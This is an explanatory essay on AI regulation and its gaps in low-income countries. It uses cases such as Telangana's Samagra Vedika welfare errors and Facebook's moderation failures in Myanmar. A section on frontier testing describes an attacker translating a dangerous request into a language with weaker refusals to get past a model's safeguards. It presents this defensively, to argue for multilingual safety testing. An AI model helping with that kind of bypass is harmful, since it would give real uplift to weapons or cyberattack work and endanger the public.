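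The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework is voluntary and has no list of risky uses. Each organisation decides how much risk to accept and follows four groups of practices, which NIST calls govern, map, measure and manage. The World Bank notes that laws in Colorado and Texas let companies cite compliance with the framework as a defence against liability. A company has less reason to follow the framework in a country where nobody is likely to sue.

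Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other leading developers also write their own frontier safety policies. These set thresholds for dangerous model capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, and call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. They do not cover wrongly refused welfare payments.

| | EU AI Act | NIST framework | Frontier safety policies |
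|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a system risky | Its use, or the product it is part of | The organisation's own assessment | A dangerous capability |
| Who does the checking | Providers, deployers and national authorities | The organisation itself | The developer, sometimes with outside testers |
| Language | Authorities must receive documents in a language they understand, but there is no list of languages to test | Guidance on generative AI names weaker performance in some languages as a risk | Thresholds do not depend on language |
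| Place of use | Data must suit the place where the provider intends people to use the system, but the Act covers only systems that affect the EU | Tests should resemble the conditions of use | Thresholds do not depend on place |

The AI Act and the NIST framework both take a sensible approach to transfer. Each would have the maker of a clinic tool for Kano test it on data from a similar place. But the AI Act doesn't apply in Kano, and the NIST framework is voluntary.

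### Appealing against a welfare decision in Telangana

The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of many high-risk decisions and a way to complain to an authority. These measures protect people only if complaints lead to corrections. A welfare system in the southern Indian state of Telangana shows what can happen when they don't.

The system, Samagra Vedika, combines records from up to 30 government databases into a profile of each resident. Officials use it to decide who can have a food security card, which lets poor families buy subsidised grain. A family that owns a car doesn't qualify. Because different databases spell names and addresses differently, the software scores how likely two records are to belong to the same person. If the score passes a threshold, the software treats the records as a match, as Amnesty International (2024) explains in a technical study.

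Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), an investigation for Al Jazeera, describes how software confused Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. Officials had cancelled his family's subsidised-food card in 2016, and in 2021 they rejected its renewal because of the car. His wife, Bismillah Bee, found the car's real owner with help from a charity. Officials then accepted that the software was wrong but refused her again, saying her family earned too much, which the investigation found was untrue. By January 2024 she had gone without subsidised food for more than seven years.

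Officials could overrule the Samagra Vedika software if they gave reasons and evidence, but they often upheld its decisions even when families proved them wrong. An assessor who checked only whether a human could overrule the software would therefore have passed it.

Winning in court didn't necessarily bring food either. The state's High Court found another woman, Maher Bee, eligible for a card, but she could get one only when the government next issued new ones. The software had recorded her family as car owners, though her husband has a paralysed leg and can't drive.

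People also can't appeal against an automated decision if they don't know about it. Telangana cancelled cards without notice. Nearly all of the 121 economies in a World Bank database have a data protection law, but only 43 require organisations to tell people when they are subject to an automated decision.

Rich countries have had similar failures. In the Netherlands, an algorithm drove false accusations of child-benefit fraud that affected 26,000 parents. The scandal eventually brought down the government. Telangana, by contrast, went on to use the same technology for new ration cards, South First reports.

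### Moderating content in Burmese

Companies that offer AI products usually add filters and human reviewers to catch harmful content that the model lets through. This works only if the filters and reviewers can handle the language people are using. Social media platforms have relied on the same approach for longer, and Myanmar is one of the best-documented places where it failed.

Hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, spread on Facebook before and during the violent campaign by Myanmar's army against them in 2017. Reuters reported in 2018 that only two of the people reviewing Facebook posts in early 2015 could speak Burmese. It also found that Facebook's translation tool had turned a Burmese post calling for Muslims to be killed into an English sentence about a rainbow. A reviewer who relied on that translation would have had no reason to remove the post. UN investigators called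 Facebook's response slow and ineffective, and the company acknowledged in November 2018 that it had not done enough.

Facebook's rules already banned incitement in every country, so the problem was enforcement. The Myanmar case can't show how much violence better moderation would have prevented, because the army planned and carried out much of it. Today's models also handle Burmese far better than the tools of 2018 did. But models can still refuse harmful requests less reliably in low-resource languages, so a company could have one policy for all languages and enforce it well in only some.

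### Regulators without money, access or leverage

A binding law needs a regulator with enough staff to examine AI systems. In a World Bank survey, 43 percent of data protection authorities in low-income countries strongly disagreed that their budget was adequate, compared with 15 percent in high-income countries. Regulators everywhere have reason to say they need more money, but that alone wouldn't explain such a large difference.

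Regulators also need access to the system. Amnesty International spent a year trying to audit Samagra Vedika from outside. It couldn't get the code, so it planned to test EntityMatch, the commercial product the system is based on, with made-up records. The product cost too much, and Amnesty never completed the audit.

Journalists had no more success. The state's IT department refused to give them the source code because the vendor, Posidex, had "rights over" it. Indian law allows the release of trade secrets when the public interest is strong enough, but according to Amnesty International the department didn't consider this. A regulator would have more legal power than a charity or a newspaper, but might still have to fight the vendor for access.

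Trade agreements can make access harder still. Some restrict governments from requiring companies to disclose source code, which the World Bank warns can block audits. The digital trade protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area avoids the problem by letting regulators inspect algorithms when the public interest requires it.

Even a regulator that wins its case may have little leverage over a foreign company. In 2025 a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta for breaking consumer and data protection law, and Meta said it might leave the country. The same threat would probably worry the EU less, because few large companies would be willing to leave the European market. But European regulators have trouble collecting fines too. Italy has yet to enforce a €20 million fine against Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company.

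### What a recorded case can show

One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen, and often how, but not how common it is. Official error rates may not establish that either.

Telangana's government has said that its system links a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5 percent of cases. That doesn't mean that less than 5 percent of cancelled cards were mistakes. Suppose 1,000 families have cards and 100 of them don't qualify. The table compares a strict threshold for matching records with a loose one. (All the numbers are invented.)

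| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible families who lose their card | 70 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Eligible families who lose their card | 9 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Cards cancelled | 79 | 140 |
| Mistakes as a share of all families | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| Mistakes as a share of cancelled cards | 11% | 32% |

With the loose threshold, the software is wrong about fewer than 5 percent of all families, yet nearly a third of the cancelled cards are mistakes. A government that counts every cancelled card as money saved would prefer this threshold because it cancels more cards. Amnesty International argues that Telangana has this incentive, since it needs to justify the cost of the system. When the state presented Samagra Vedika to the World Bank, it listed saving money as the first benefit.

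The largest outside check began in April 2022, when India's Supreme Court ordered the state to re-examine about 1.9 million cancelled cards. By July, officials had received 491,899 applications, processed 205,734 and approved 15,471, or 7.5 percent of those processed. The investigation concludes that at least 7.5 percent of the cards were wrongly cancelled, but the true share could be lower, because families with a strong case were probably more likely to apply and some of those approved may have become poorer since losing their card. The share could also be higher, because some wrongly excluded families may never have heard of the review or may have met officials who trusted the software.

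The known approvals are only 0.8 percent of the cancelled cards. If 7.5 percent of cancellations were wrong, about 143,000 families would have lost their cards by mistake. Samagra Vedika can't have caused every mistake, because the state cancelled the 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019 but introduced the system for food rations only in 2016.

The state's defence is no more precise. An official told South First that the system's "efficiency rate" had improved from 84 percent. That earlier rate is hard to reconcile with an error rate below 5 percent, unless the two figures measure different things. The official also said that Al Jazeera had found only one genuine applicant who was excluded, but the journalists had also visited three families and confirmed that the software had wrongly tagged all of them.

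Details can change when others retell a case. The World Bank opens its chapter on regulation with what seems to be Bismillah Bee's story, but describes her husband as a street vendor whom the system confused with a restaurant owner. Although the main point is the same, anyone counting incidents from summaries could record one family as two.

### Why poor countries have few recorded incidents

Investigations like the one in Telangana take a lot of time and money. Rebelo (2025), in *How to hold algorithms accountable in India*, reports that Divij Joshi, one of the investigators, first looked into the story in 2019 and 2020. The team later won a grant and spent more than a year on it. For a related investigation in Haryana, where people lost benefits because a family database wrongly listed them as dead, journalists filed nearly 100 requests under India's freedom of information law. They obtained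 the names of hundreds of thousands of rejected applicants but couldn't afford to visit them all, so they focused on people already named in local news or court petitions.

Cases found this way help explain how a system fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often. The same is true of a survey about Uber's facial recognition, which locked Indian drivers out of their accounts after small changes in their appearance. The journalist Varsha Bansal and two students collected 300 responses in five cities, checked them, and kept 150. Drivers who had lost work had more reason to answer, so the survey can't show what share of all drivers were affected.

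India has a freedom of information law, active courts and many journalists. In countries without them, similar failures may leave no public record. Africa had 66 active fact-checking organisations in 2025 for 1.5 billion people, while Europe had 139 for half as many. Fact-checkers mostly examine false claims, not software, but the counts give a rough idea of how many people are available to investigate such failures.

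Databases of AI incidents, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, rely largely on news reports, so their counts depend on whether victims know AI was involved, whether they reach a journalist, and whether the story appears in a language the database covers. In an invented example, software wrongly denies benefits to 1,000 people in each of two countries. In the richer country, 50 percent of them learn that software was involved, 10 percent of those reach a journalist, and 90 percent of the resulting stories appear in a covered language, which produces 45 records. In the poorer country, the corresponding shares are 10, 5 and 20 percent, which produces one record. The poorer country would look 45 times safer, although the same number of people were harmed.

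Mandatory reporting could reduce this bias, but the AI Act's reporting rule won't help poorer countries much. It requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to authorities in the EU country where the incidents happened. If the same system fails in Nigeria, the Act doesn't require the provider to tell regulators there. A low incident count from Nigeria or Chad is therefore very weak evidence that AI systems are safe in those countries.

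### The gravest risks in every language

Language poses a different problem for tests of the most dangerous capabilities, because a weakness in one language can endanger people who don't speak it. In a July 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum examines tests of whether models could help with advanced cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Most of these tests are in English, and even multilingual tests of ordinary safety usually cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

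English-only tests can miss danger because a model's safeguards may work less well in another language, and because the model may be able to draw on technical knowledge that exists mainly in other languages. The brief adds that researchers still don't know whether weaker safety outside English comes from the model or from the filters around it, and recommends testing the two separately so that developers know which to fix.

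Weighting each language by its number of users makes sense for everyday harms, but in deliberate attacks the language with the weakest safeguards matters most, because an attacker can choose it. Suppose a model refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests in each of 50 languages but only 60 percent in one more. The average is still 98 percent, but someone in London or Lagos could translate a request into that language and translate the answer back. The forum therefore advises developers to cover more languages when testing whether safeguards can be bypassed than they do in ordinary tests, and to report results by language.

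Refusal rates are a poor guide to danger, though, as the tests in Yoruba showed. The forum proposes measuring "uplift", how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that testers divide a harmless practice task into ten steps. An English speaker completes six steps with a web search and seven with the model, an uplift of one. A speaker of a language with few technical websites completes two steps with a search and six with the model, an uplift of four. The model is less capable in the second language but helps the user more. The difference in uplift would shrink if the second person could also read English or use a translation tool, so testers have to decide which kind of user they are worried about.

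Local conditions can also change how dangerous a model's answer is. Information that adds little risk where the government controls access to biological materials may be more dangerous where it doesn't. This is a weakness of safety policies that use the same threshold everywhere, because a model could fall below the threshold in a test designed around American laboratories and still give meaningful help to an attacker in a country with fewer controls.

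No developer can run full tests in 7,000 languages, so the brief suggests three tiers. A small group of high-priority languages would get full tests, a larger group basic tests, and low-resource languages at least a minimum safety check. Even this would be difficult, because each test needs people who know both the language and the dangerous subject, and export controls can limit who may see the questions.

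The brief offers advice rather than new test results. In February 2026, the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments had also recognised the need for tests in under-represented languages. Neither document shows how many languages any developer now uses in its most serious tests.

### Whether to copy rich-country rules

The World Bank advises poorer countries to start with voluntary industry standards and the laws they already have. It warns against copying rules that a country can't enforce. It also finds too little evidence to recommend broad AI laws like the EU's to every developing country. Six economies outside the EU have passed such laws, five in 2025 and one in 2026, and none is low-income. Some alternatives to a full law are expensive too. In finance, regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products, have cost from about $25,000 to more than $1 million.

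Existing laws have stopped some uses of AI. In 2023 Senegal's data protection authority blocked a company from using facial recognition to monitor its staff, and Kenya's authority suspended Worldcoin, which was scanning people's eyes to create digital identities. In January 2026 the Philippines used its cybercrime law to block Grok, xAI's chatbot, over sexually explicit images made without people's consent. The government lifted the ban five days later, after xAI added safeguards. These examples show that regulators outside rich countries can act without a special AI law. But none of the three countries is low-income, and these cases don't show how many harmful systems the regulators missed.

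Amnesty International wants binding rules. It calls for all states to require companies to assess how public-sector systems could affect human rights, and to set up independent oversight and ways for people to challenge decisions. It argues that governments should never deploy a system that could violate human rights if nobody can prevent the violations.

The case for binding rules is strongest where people can't switch providers. Voluntary standards work partly because customers can avoid companies that ignore them. Bismillah Bee couldn't get a food security card from another provider. The vendor's customer was a state government that wanted to cut spending, so the people with the most to lose had almost no influence over the vendor.

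The World Bank accepts part of this argument. Its report describes voluntary standards as "not enough on their own" and recommends that governments make important ones compulsory when rights or public safety are at stake. It also recommends putting safeguards in place before harm spreads, which is hard to do with voluntary standards if the companies and agencies most likely to cause harm can ignore them.

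But binding law didn't protect Bee either. India's food security law already entitled poor families to subsidised grain, and the Supreme Court was willing to enforce it. An Indian law copied from the EU's AI Act would have classed Samagra Vedika as high-risk and let an authority demand its records. It would also have required human oversight, which Telangana already had on paper.

Countries that choose voluntary standards still import rules from rich countries. Only a third of the members of the main international committee on AI standards come from developing countries. A UN analysis of seven non-UN international AI agreements and initiatives found that seven countries, all high-income, had joined all of them, while 118 countries had joined none.

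Some useful protections need little technical expertise. A government could keep paying a benefit until an official has visited the family, and give written notice before cancelling it. In the invented example with the loose threshold, the state would keep supporting 95 ineligible families a little longer so that 45 eligible ones didn't go without food. A government could also refuse to buy any system unless the contract lets auditors inspect it. This doesn't require a new law, although a small country may have less bargaining power than Telangana, which has more than 30 million residents.

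According to the World Bank's *AI readiness is a policy choice*, Rwanda is the only one of 25 low-income countries with a published national AI strategy, and it also has a Responsible AI Office and a privacy law in line with international standards. More than half of high-income countries have published a strategy.

An AI strategy is only a rough sign of protection, because governments often promote AI as well as regulate it. India's national Economic Survey praised Samagra Vedika in 2019, when families were already losing their cards. The Pulitzer Center reports that after the investigation came out in 2024, the central government's think tank noted it internally as an example of what could go wrong.
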